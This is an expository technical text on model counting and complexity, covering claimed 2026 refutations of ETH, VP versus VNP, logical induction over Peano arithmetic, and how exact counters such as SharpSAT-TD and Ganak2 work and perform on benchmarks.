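The "O" hides constants, but the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n the algorithm is faster than 1.01^n or any similar bound. It is also eventually faster than 1.4423^m, because m clauses with three literals mention at most 3m basic statements. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a second refutation, an algorithm for three-literal clauses that takes less than exponential time. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core without human input.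 Like OpenAI's algorithm, it counts the worlds, and both results have proofs in the proof checker Lean.

The exponent falls behind n very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would still equal n at 65,536 basic statements. It would be three quarters of n at 2^64, and half of n at 2^256, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

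The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs before it uses any sophisticated technique. Szeider calculated a threshold of 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits, for the version with the best bound. For the simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables, a number with about three billion digits. In practice, the 2025 algorithm is therefore much faster whenever there are few clauses.

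According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, simpler proofs soon followed, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that uses only elementary methods. Szeider's calculation applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, so a later algorithm based on it might have a lower threshold. But the threshold would have to fall by tens of thousands of orders of magnitude before anyone could use the algorithm.

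### Lower bounds that rested on the hypothesis

The refutation has a larger effect on theory, because many results about the difficulty of counting had the form "if ETH holds, then this problem takes exponential time". *Exponential Time Complexity of the Permanent and the Tutte Polynomial* (2014) derived several of them from a weaker assumption called #ETH, which concerns counting the worlds of three-literal formulas instead of finding one. The new algorithms also count, so #ETH is false too. It could have remained true if they had only decided satisfiability.

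Other results relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), under which the possible saving over exhaustive search shrinks to nothing as clauses get longer. In 2016 Cygan and colleagues used SETH to argue that no algorithm can count in c^m steps with c below 2 when clauses may have any length. SETH implies ETH, so because ETH is false, SETH is false too.

| Claim about counting | Assumption | Status since October 2026 |
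|---|---|---|
| Two-literal clauses: exponential in the number of basic statements | #ETH | False |
| Independent sets (groups of points in a network with no two linked): exponential in the number of points | #ETH | False |
| Permanent of an n × n matrix of 0s and 1s: exponential in n | #ETH | Open |
| Clauses of any length: about 2^m for m clauses | SETH | Open |

The first claim is false because OpenAI's algorithm does what the claim rules out. The second is therefore also false, since independent sets can be described by two-literal clauses, one for each link, that rule out choosing both of the linked points.

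The other two claims have lost their support, but they could still be true. As Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, false hypotheses can have true consequences. Encoding the permanent as a CNF takes up to n² basic statements and clauses with up to n literals. Even if OpenAI's bound covered such long clauses, it would be far worse than the 2^n steps that older methods need. The new algorithm helps if each crew is qualified for at most three vessels. The formula then has at most 3n basic statements and no clause with more than three literals, so the count takes less than exponential time.

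For the same reason, the refutation doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Translating the travelling salesman problem into three-literal clauses adds so many variables that the algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods. Valiant's and Toda's theorems still hold, because neither relied on ETH.

### A limit on arithmetic circuits

The final result concerns a narrower kind of computation, but it doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. An arithmetic circuit starts from constants and variables, here the weights, and combines them using only addition and multiplication. It may reuse intermediate results as often as it likes, and its size is the number of operations. For a cancellation in the storm example, one circuit is

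w(S) · w(X) · [w(Y) + w(not Y)] + w(not S) · w(Y) · [w(X) + w(not X)]

With the original weights, the circuit gives 0.34. If the forecast changes the probability of a storm to 0.5, the same circuit gives 0.5 without any new work on the logic. Some counting programs produce circuits like this so that they can reuse them with new weights. The table method for formulas of low treewidth also amounts to an arithmetic circuit, because it only adds and multiplies weights.

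A sum with very many terms can have a small circuit. The determinant of a matrix has the same products as the permanent, except that half of them have a minus sign. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10^18 of these products, yet the determinant has polynomial-size circuits. In the late 1970s Valiant proposed that the permanent has none. He defined VP as the class of families of polynomials, one for each input size, that have moderate degree and polynomial-size circuits. VNP is the class obtained by summing a VP polynomial over all true-or-false assignments to some of its variables. The permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP, so VP and VNP differ exactly when the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits.

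On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that they differ, and OpenAI released another later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the n × n permanent needs at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Some CNFs, including those for the crews and vessels, have no polynomial-size arithmetic circuit that gives their weighted count for all possible weights. The formula for an n × n matrix has n² basic statements and about n³/2 clauses, so a circuit polynomial in the formula's size would also be polynomial in n. Setting the weights to the matrix entries, with 1 for each negated literal, would turn it into a circuit for the permanent, and no polynomial-size circuit for the permanent exists. A program that compiles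 formulas into arithmetic circuits will therefore sometimes produce a very large one, however well the program is written.

It is still unclear how large the circuits must be; the required size could be anywhere between Anthropic's lower bound and the size of the best known circuits. The lower bound is n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), up to the hidden constant. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, that is only n² for 256 crews and n³ for 134 million. The best known circuits have about 2^n operations, which is more than 10^77 for 256 crews.

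The theorem also applies only to computations that treat the weights as indivisible quantities. An ordinary program can read their individual bits, and this sometimes helps. Aaronson notes that the permanent and the determinant are equal in arithmetic where adding and subtracting give the same result. Arithmetic that tracks only whether numbers are even or odd is one example, so a program can find the last binary digit of the permanent of a whole-number matrix in polynomial time by computing the determinant. For the matrix with rows 1 2 and 3 4, the permanent is 10 and the determinant is −2, both even. An arithmetic circuit over the real numbers has no operation that reads off a digit. Nobody knows whether a program that works with bits could compute the whole permanent quickly, and Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that VP ≠ VNP doesn't even imply the corresponding result for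 circuits made of AND, OR and NOT.

So it remains open whether #P problems have polynomial-time algorithms. A proof that P and NP differ would rule them out, but Fortnow sees no good approach to one in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH and rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. Even if P and NP were equal, exact counting might still be hard, because there is no known way to turn a fast algorithm for finding solutions into a fast one for counting them exactly.

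## Sentences of arithmetic: what no program can do and what can be reached in the limit

With finitely many basic statements, a computer with enough time could list every world and work out any probability. This is no longer guaranteed for sentences about all whole numbers, which use "for all" and "there exists" and which logicians call first-order sentences. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for proving such sentences, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. In PA one can state Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One can also state, in coded form, what a given computer program outputs.

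### Coherence over a set of axioms

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define an assignment P of probabilities to sentences as coherent over PA if

- P(A) = 1 for every theorem A of PA, and
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever PA proves that A and B are not both true.

It follows that refutable sentences have probability 0. If PA proves "not A", then "not A" has probability 1. The probabilities of A and "not A" must add up to 1, so A has probability 0.

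A world now assigns true or false to every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting PA. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent assignment of probabilities comes from a probability distribution over such worlds, just as it does for finitely many basic statements. The reasoner has some freedom only in assigning probabilities to sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes.

Coherence rules out uncertainty about the output of a computation. If a program outputs 7, the record of its run proves that it does, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without computing anything.

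### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

Suppose a program took any sentence of arithmetic and always output a number within 1/4 of the sentence's probability under some coherent assignment. We could then build a program R that outputs "yes" if that number is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Theorems have probability 1, so their estimates are at least 3/4 and R outputs "yes". Refutable sentences have probability 0, so their estimates are at most 1/4 and R outputs "no". R could give either answer for the remaining sentences.

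No such R exists. If it did, one could write a program Q that does the following:

1. Form the sentence S, "program Q outputs 0". (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.)
2. Run R on S.
3. Output 1 if R's answer is "yes", and 0 if it is "no".

If R outputs "yes", Q outputs 1. PA can then refute S from the record of the run, so R should have output "no". If R outputs "no", Q outputs 0, so S is a theorem and R should have output "yes". R is wrong either way. The argument assumes only that PA is consistent, and it works for any axioms that can describe computations.

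The same trick works against any program that assigns a probability to every sentence. From the program's code, we can write a sentence S that is either a theorem to which the program assigns probability at most 1/2 or a refutable sentence to which it assigns probability above 1/2. A bookmaker can find out which by running the program on S and doing one more step, so slightly more computing time than the program used is enough to win at least half a unit per ticket.

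The proof doesn't apply to a finite list of sentences, because a coherent table of probabilities exists for any such list and some program contains that table. Finding that program may be hard.

First-order reasoning about probability is difficult even without arithmetic. Martín Abadi and Joseph Halpern showed in 1994 that no program can list all the valid first-order statements about probabilities attached to possible worlds. This holds even if the statements can mention only one property of objects, such as "x is red". If the number of objects has a fixed limit, as it does in most practical systems, a program can decide which statements are valid.

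### Learning a general rule from its instances

Coherence over PA permits some strange beliefs. A reasoner could be certain that a program is still running after one step, after two steps, and so on for every number of steps, yet give probability 1/2 to the claim that it stops at some point. Gaifman proposed a condition that excludes this:

P(for all x, F(x)) = lim P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)) as n grows

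In other words, the probability of a general rule must be the limit of the probabilities that its first n instances all hold.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) show in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that a reasoner needs Gaifman's condition to learn rules from examples. A rule implies its instances, so its probability given the first n instances is P(rule) divided by P(first n instances). Suppose the rule has probability 0.2. If Gaifman's condition holds, the denominator falls towards 0.2 and the ratio rises towards 1. If the denominator levels off at 0.5, the ratio never exceeds 0.4, however many instances the reasoner sees.

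The rule must also start with a positive probability, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Hutter and colleagues prove that some assignment satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in a suitable world (roughly, one where the language has enough names for the objects in it). Under this assignment, evidence can confirm any general rule that is true in such a world. No assignment that satisfies Gaifman's condition can give positive probability to all satisfiable sentences, because some are true only in worlds with unnamed objects, and the condition gives those worlds zero probability.

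In arithmetic, a reasoner who accepts PA and obeys Gaifman's condition must know every truth, including those that PA can't prove. PA settles every sentence without quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), such as "7 × 8 = 56". If every instance of a rule is true and has probability 1, Gaifman's condition gives the rule probability 1 too. Repeating this step for sentences with more and more quantifiers shows that every true sentence of arithmetic must have probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

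### What a program can approximate

A program that can't compute an assignment may still be able to approximate it, by producing a series of estimates for each sentence that converges to the right probability. It doesn't have to give a bound on the error of any estimate. For example, suppose the sentence is "program f eventually halts", and the nth estimate is 0 if f is still running after n steps and 1 if it has stopped. The estimates converge to 1 if f halts and to 0 if it doesn't, although no program can decide in general which programs halt.

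No program's estimates can converge to the truth values of all sentences of arithmetic. A formula of arithmetic can describe the limit of any program's estimates, but Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski found in 2013 that there is also a problem with a much weaker demand, that a reasoner's probabilities be approximable and approach certainty for every true statement of the form "f never halts". A reasoner that meets this demand and has some plausible coherence properties will give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true sentences of a more complex kind, such as "f halts on every input". *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced the result.

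Full coherence over PA leads to such low probabilities because otherwise one could determine in the limit which programs halt on every input, which computability theory rules out. If f runs forever on some input, say 12, then "f never halts on input 12" has probability 1, and so does "f runs forever on some input", which follows from it. Suppose "f halts on every input" had probability at least 0.01 whenever it was true. Then "f runs forever on some input" would have probability 1 when true and at most 0.99 when false, so one could determine in the limit which is the case by checking whether the estimates settle above or below 0.995. The same argument works with any other positive number in place of 0.01.

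Garrabrant and colleagues note that Hutter's distribution has no computable approximation. They also note that no method can combine approximability, coherence in the limit and certainty about every true general rule, so they give up the certainty.

### Coherent in the end, arbitrary until then

In 2012, Demski described a coherent assignment of probabilities that a program can approximate. As Hahn explains, the construction draws random sentences one after another, with long sentences less likely, and skips any that contradict the earlier ones or already follow from them. If this process continues forever, it decides every sentence, and P(A) is the chance that A comes out true. No program can carry out the process exactly, because no program can always determine whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. But a program can keep searching for contradictions and revise its estimates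 when it finds one.

Coherence in the limit does not constrain the probabilities at any finite stage. A program could give 100% to both "f outputs 0" and "f outputs 1" until f finishes, then correct the error. It would still be coherent in the limit, but it would be useless for predicting computations too long to run.

*Inductive Coherence* tries to repair this by looking at whole sequences of sentences. The sequences must be easy to write down, meaning that a program can output the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, even if proving it takes far longer. At stage n, the reasoner's probability for the nth sentence must satisfy three conditions:

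- The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
- If each sentence in a sequence implies the next, the probabilities converge.
- If exactly one of three sentences is provably true at each n, their probabilities sum to 1 in the limit.

The condition on triples implies that the probabilities of a sequence of theorems go to 1, since a contradiction can fill the other two places in each triple. So if a program can quickly generate true statements about long computations, the reasoner eventually gives each of them a high probability without waiting for its proof. The condition also applies to sequences that repeat one sentence forever, which makes the probabilities coherent in the limit.

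To meet these conditions, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* changes Demski's process to draw random programs instead of random sentences. Each program outputs a possibly infinite list of sentences, so one short program can add an entire pattern of sentences.

Inductive coherence makes the probabilities that a digit of π is 0, 1, and so on through 9 sum to about 1. None of the conditions requires each probability to be about 10%.

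### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction replaces the list of conditions with a single requirement, a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market with three parts:

- **Prices.** On each day n, the reasoner sets a price from 0 to 1 for a share in each sentence. Like a ticket in a Dutch book, a share pays 1 if the sentence is true.
- **A deductive process.** A theorem prover adds finitely many theorems to a public list each day. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
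- **Traders.** A trader is a program that produces orders to buy and sell shares each day, in time polynomial in n. The orders can depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Many shares never pay out, because PA neither proves nor refutes the sentence. A trader's holdings are therefore valued in each plausible world, which is an assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a logical inductor.

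Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 100, the trader can never lose more than 50. From then on each share is worth 1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 0.50 a day forever and exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. If PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and A is priced at 0.20 and B at 0.30, a trader can buy one share of each for 0.50. Once "A or B" is on the list, the pair is worth at least 1 in every plausible world.

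The criterion is weaker than coherence because it tolerates finite losses and only considers bettors with limited computing time.

### Finding the prices

The reasoner has to choose prices before the traders act, but their orders depend on the prices. The algorithm resolves this circularity with a fixed point. For any proposed prices, it computes how many shares of each sentence the traders would order in total, adds that number to the sentence's price, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. This rule is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

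At such prices, the traders' combined order for each sentence is zero, unless they are buying at a price of 1 or selling at a price of 0. In all three cases, the combined order can't make a profit. For example, if one trader orders 0.9 − p shares at price p and another orders 0.3 − p, their combined order is 1.2 − 2p, which is zero at a price of 0.6.

The continuity requirement matters for sentences like "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5". If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 0.5 and sell otherwise, no price would balance the orders. A continuous trader has to move from buying to selling gradually, so the orders balance at some price in between. A price near 0.5 still differs from the sentence's truth value by about 1/2, but the argument about program Q shows that a reasoner can't do much better on a sentence like this.

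The complete algorithm has three components:

1. The market maker takes a single trader and finds prices close enough to a fixed point that the trader gains at most 2^−n on day n in any world. The trader's total gain therefore stays below 1.
2. The budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than a set budget b in any plausible world. Without budgets, the unlimited losses of one trader could cancel the gains of another when the algorithm combines them.
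3. The trading firm combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It lists them by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and brings in the kth trader on day k. It includes each trader once for every whole-number budget b, with weight 2^−(k+b).

The firm's losses total at most 2, the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b. If a polynomial-time trader could exploit the market, its share of the firm would grow without limit and outweigh those losses, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the market maker treats the firm as its single trader and keeps the firm's gain below 1, so no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

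### What the criterion guarantees

Most of the theorems have the same kind of proof: if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit them.

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader holding at most one share could buy low, sell high and gain at least 0.2 each time. The limiting prices are also coherent over PA. If incompatible sentences A and B had limiting prices that didn't add up to that of "A or B", a trader could wait for the prices to settle and the incompatibility to appear on the list, then make the same riskless trade every day.

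The price of a sentence that PA can't refute never goes to 0. A trader with one unit of money could spend 0.50 on a share when the price is below 1/2, 0.25 on another when it is below 1/4, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most 1 in total, and all of them would pay out in the worlds where the sentence is true. Likewise, the price of a sentence that PA can't prove never goes to 1.

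The sentence "PA is consistent" shows how a logical inductor violates Gaifman's condition. For any given length, PA can prove by exhaustive checking that no shorter proof leads to a contradiction, and the inductor's probability for each of these instances goes to 1. But by Gödel's theorem, PA can't prove that it is consistent, so the probability of "PA is consistent" settles below 1.

Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs are available. Suppose a program g always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA has no general proof of this. For each n, "g(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because running g(n) proves it, but the run may take far more than n days. The price of the nth sentence on day n still goes to 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep making money by buying one of these sentences at a low price, waiting for its proof and then buying another. Garrabrant and colleagues compare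 this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

The prices also eventually come close to satisfying known relations between sentences. When n is large, the day-n prices of "g(n) is 0", "g(n) is 1" and "g(n) is 2" sum to about 1, even if no one can tell which is true. The same holds for any linear relation that a polynomial-time program can list. For example, if exactly three sentences are true in each successive group of seven, the prices in each group will eventually sum to about 3.

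### A far digit of π

Let the nth sentence be "the digit of π at position a(n) is a 7", where a(n) comes from the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that a(1), a(2) and a(3) are 3, 7 and 61, while a(4) has too many digits to write out. The fourth sentence is still short, but nobody will compute the digit it refers to.

The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10% as n grows if the digits look random, meaning that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a series of positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. If the price were repeatedly below 9%, a trader could buy shares at those times and gain at least 0.01 per share on average. If it were repeatedly above 11%, the trader could sell. The price of "the digit is odd" similarly approaches 50%. Once a proof establishes a particular digit, the prices of the sentences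 about that digit move to 0 or 1.

The digits appear random, but nobody has proved that they are. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) wrote in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that they knew of no proof that predicting the nth digit better than chance takes even n steps.

Sensible probabilities can look badly calibrated when the outcomes come in groups. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a list of sentences about the parity of far-off digits, in which the first sentence appears once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But after a group of a billion true sentences, at least about 90% of the list so far will be true, and that share will drop to about 10% or less if the next group is false. Logical inductors are guaranteed to be calibrated only if the frequency of true sentences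 settles down, or if they learn whether earlier sentences were true before assigning a probability to the next.

### The cost of a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". The market maker tries one candidate set of prices after another, testing each against every assignment of true and false to the sentences the traders mention. With 100 sentences, testing even one candidate set is infeasible. The paper gives no formula for the running time, because that time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices.

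No program can compute how long any given price will take to become accurate, either. If a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem. We would search at the same time for a proof and for a price that falls outside a margin after the day computed for it. One search would always succeed, because a theorem has a proof and the price of a non-theorem settles below 1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no program can compute such a day for every sentence and margin.

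The criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day either. A logical inductor still meets it if every price is set to 0 on day 23, or on any finite number of days. Its prices could be nonsense for the first trillion days, so no finite record of a real system's answers can show whether the system meets the criterion.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises the theory on similar grounds. The theory gives no upper limits on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and no useful estimates of how much computation a given task will need. Someone who wants a probability for Goldbach's conjecture also can't make a logical inductor concentrate on relevant sentences.

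One way to reduce the computation is to weaken the traders. The same construction works with traders limited to linear time or to small groups of sentences, though it guarantees less. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested choosing a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then finding approximate prices by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks. They left open whether such a program would learn to follow logical patterns in practice.

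### Adversarial proofs and repeated decisions

A reasoner who learns from proofs may be vulnerable to someone who chooses which proofs to show. Suppose the reasoner gives A and B probability 1/2 each, treats them as independent, and updates by ruling out worlds that contradict each new theorem. B is a theorem, but the other person proves only the weaker statement "A implies B". This removes the worlds where A is true and B is false, so P(A) falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Doing the same with a second theorem lowers it to 1/5, and with a third to 1/9. Proofs of "not A implies B" would raise P(A).

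*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a reasoner whose probabilities can't be manipulated indefinitely in this way. The reasoner treats the truths of mathematics as if a random process selected them one at a time. Any undecided sentence could be selected next, so its probability stays between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, whatever the order of proofs. The reasoner's probabilities also converge.

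Oesterheld and colleagues apply the ideas behind logical induction to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent compares itself with a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and predict its reward. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

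- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

In round t, suppose the agent can either take a sure payment x or bet on the binary digit of π at position 2^t, which pays 1 if the digit is 1. The hypothesis "take x and expect x" is always right, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually be at least x. The agent also can't keep rejecting the hypothesis "bet on the digit and expect 0.49", because betting earns 0.5 on average if the digits are unpredictable. The same applies to 0.499 and so on, so in the limit the estimate must also be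 at least 0.5. Because the estimates can't be too high on average, the agent must earn the larger of x and 0.5. It can do this only by nearly always betting when x is below 0.5 and taking the payment when x is above 0.5.

The theory also covers choices that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing otherwise. An agent who knew all logical facts, including its own choice, would always have reason to choose the other option, so no such agent can exist. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 1/2.

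Agents of this kind avoid Dutch books in the limit, and a program with bounded computing power can meet the requirements. But the guarantees apply only to long series of decisions, so the agent needn't bet at even odds on the first digits it sees. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture.

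## How exact counting programs work and how much they solve

Programs called model counters compute exact plain or weighted counts for formulas with finitely many basic statements. Although the worst cases are hard, these programs succeed on many CNF formulas with thousands of basic statements. Several of the best use the same basic search, which Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche (2026) describe and analyse in *Proof Systems That Tightly Characterise Model Counting Algorithms*.

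### Branching, splitting and reuse

Take a short version of the ferry timetable, with six sailings A to F, in which at least one of any two consecutive sailings runs:

(A or B) and (B or C) and (C or D) and (D or E) and (E or F)

A counter could work through the 64 worlds like this:

1. Branch on C, and first suppose that C runs. The clauses "B or C" and "C or D" are then true, so the program deletes them. This leaves "A or B" and "(D or E) and (E or F)".
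2. Split. The two remaining parts have no statement in common, so the program can count each one separately and multiply. "A or B" can come true in 3 ways.
3. In the other part, branch on D. If D runs, only "E or F" remains, which has 3 ways, and the program stores that number in a cache. If D doesn't run, E must run and F is free, which gives 2 ways. This part has 5 ways in all, so there are 3 × 5 = 15 worlds in which C runs.
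4. Now suppose that C doesn't run. B and D must both run, which leaves only "E or F". The program finds the answer, 3, in the cache. A is free, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 worlds.

The total is 21. For a weighted count, the program follows the same steps but uses weights instead of counts. If each sailing runs with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the formula has probability 0.954.

The savings are much larger on big formulas. If 100 statements split into two groups of 50, the program has at most 2^50 cases to try for each group, instead of 2^100 for both together. The cache helps when the same leftover part recurs in different branches. The program also runs a satisfiability solver on each leftover formula so it can abandon a branch that contains no worlds.

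The choice of which statement to branch on matters a great deal. Branching on A first would not have split the timetable into two substantial parts. The counter SharpSAT-TD looks for statements like C by first arranging the formula in a tree of overlapping groups, the kind of tree used to define treewidth. Other counters look for a small "independent support", a set of statements that determines all the rest. In the earlier translation of the storm example, the storm and the two coins determine whether the operator cancels the ferry. Once a program has settled those three, it only has to check whether a world remains.

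### From a search to a circuit

If the program records its search, the record is a logical circuit. Each branch becomes an OR of two cases that exclude each other, because the statement being branched on is true in one and false in the other. Each split becomes an AND of parts that share no statements. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) calls a circuit with both properties a deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF. "Deterministic" refers to the exclusive ORs, "decomposable" refers to the ANDs, and "negation normal form" means that "not" applies only to basic statements. According to *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026), the counters c2d, Dsharp, D4 and SharpSAT-TD all produce a special kind of d-DNNF in which every OR is a branch on one statement.

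Replacing each AND with a multiplication and each OR with an addition turns the circuit into arithmetic. Multiplying is correct because the parts of an AND share no statements, and adding is correct because no world falls under both cases of an OR. The original CNF has neither property. For example, "A or B" and "B or C" each have probability 0.99, but they share B, so the probability that both hold is 0.981, while multiplying would give 0.9801.

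Let the small letters a to f be the probabilities that the sailings run. The circuit for the timetable is then

g = a + (1 − a)·b
h = e + (1 − e)·f
P = c·g·[d·h + (1 − d)·e] + (1 − c)·b·d·h

The value h, for "E or F", appears twice, but the program computes it once, as it did with the cache. Any weighted count takes one pass through the circuit, in time proportional to its size. Most of the computing time goes into building the circuit, and for some formulas every such circuit is enormous.

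### One compilation, many answers

With a compiled circuit, a reasoner can change the weights or add evidence without repeating the search. To find the probability that D doesn't run, given that the timetable obeys its rule, the reasoner gives "D runs" weight 0 and makes another pass through the circuit. Dividing the result, 0.080, by the probability that the timetable obeys its rule, 0.954, gives 0.084. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) lists other questions a reasoner can answer with the same circuit under any such evidence, such as whether any world remains and which world comes kth in a fixed order. Picking k at random then gives a random world.

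Suppose compilation takes an hour and each pass a tenth of a second. Ten thousand questions then take about 77 minutes, while counting from scratch for an hour each time would take more than a year. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) reports a real case, with formulas that also contain conditions on numbers. The researchers took the 100 problems that had taken longest to prepare and ran 1,000 counting questions on the compiled circuits, which handled all of them within the time limit.

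All the probabilities a reasoner reads from one circuit with one set of weights come from a single distribution, so they are coherent with each other. If the reasoner revises the probability of F between two questions, the weights change and the two answers come from different distributions, so they may not be coherent.

Adding rules after compilation takes more computation than changing weights. A single new clause is violated only in worlds where all its literals are false, so the reasoner can compute the weight of those worlds in one pass and subtract it. With several new clauses, some worlds violate more than one, and correcting for the overlaps takes up to 2^k passes for k clauses. Ten clauses can take about a thousand passes and thirty about a billion, so at some point recompiling is better.

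*Towards Projected and Incremental Pseudoboolean Model Counting* (2025) tested counters on formulas that change four times, with one count at the start and another after each change. PBCount2, a counter built for this task, completed 1,618 of these five-count series. The general-purpose counters D4 and GPMC each completed fewer than 1,000.

### How many formulas the programs solve

Since 2020, researchers have compared counters at an annual Model Counting Competition. Soos and Meel (2025), in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, tested their program Ganak2 on 1,600 formulas, with a limit of one hour each. Ganak2 counted 1,121 of them, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier program. According to the paper's accompanying files, the formulas came from the four main tracks of the 2023 and 2024 competitions. The median formula had 2,297 basic statements, and simplifying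 the formulas before the search reduced the median to 410.

"Probabilistic exact" means the program has a small chance of returning a wrong count. To save memory, Ganak caches a short code for each leftover formula instead of the formula itself, and two different formulas could get the same code. Sharma et al. (2019), in *GANAK*, tested the original version and found that its count was correct on every benchmark.

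The share of competition formulas that a program solves depends partly on how the organisers choose them. In *The Model Counting Competition 2020*, Fichte, Hecher and Hamiti (2020) report running five existing counters on every candidate formula for up to two hours. They then picked 200 formulas for the plain counting track, of which 160 had taken at least a minute, including 20 that none of the five could count. A set like this is good for ranking programs but a poor guide to how often a counter succeeds on formulas not picked for difficulty.

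For *Model Counting in the Wild*, Shaw and Meel (2024) instead collected 2,262 formulas from 11 applications. They gave each of six counters an hour per formula, on one processor core with 16 GB of memory. Five of the counters use the search described above. The sixth, ApproxMC, estimates the count, and in this test each estimate had at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

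SharpSAT-TD did best on ordinary counting, with 811 of 1,080 formulas, or 75%. (The paper's breakdown by application adds up to 1,169 formulas, which would make it 69%.) The results varied widely between applications:

| Application | Formulas | Counted by SharpSAT-TD | Estimated by ApproxMC | Average treewidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux configuration | 135 | 130 | 7 | 21.5 |
| Industrial product lines | 128 | 126 | 4 | 18.3 |
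| Reliability of power networks | 256 | 165 | 145 | 34.3 |
| Information leaks in software | 117 | 89 | 50 | 66.8 |
| Reproducibility of software bugs | 93 | 91 | 91 | 9.1 |
| Bayesian networks | 29 | 29 | 29 | 15.5 |
| Cryptography | 411 | 181 | 389 | 41.5 |

The other 1,182 formulas required projected counts. A projected count ignores some of the statements, so worlds that differ only in those statements count as one. ApproxMC solved 1,041 of these formulas, while the best exact counter, GPMC, solved 434. Choosing the right program for each formula would have solved 2,106 of all 2,262 formulas.

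*CSB* (2026) gives a more direct measure of how much harder exact counting is, because the same tool has an exact and an approximate mode. On 661 problems about fixed-length binary numbers, the exact mode counted 418 and the approximate mode 640. The exact mode took 2,796 seconds on average and the approximate mode 368.

### What makes a formula easy

Treewidth is the best single predictor of running time in Shaw and Meel's data, but not a strong one. Its correlation with running time was between 0.38 and 0.48 for the five search-based counters, so it accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. For ApproxMC, that correlation was close to zero, and the size of the independent support correlated only weakly with running time (0.27).

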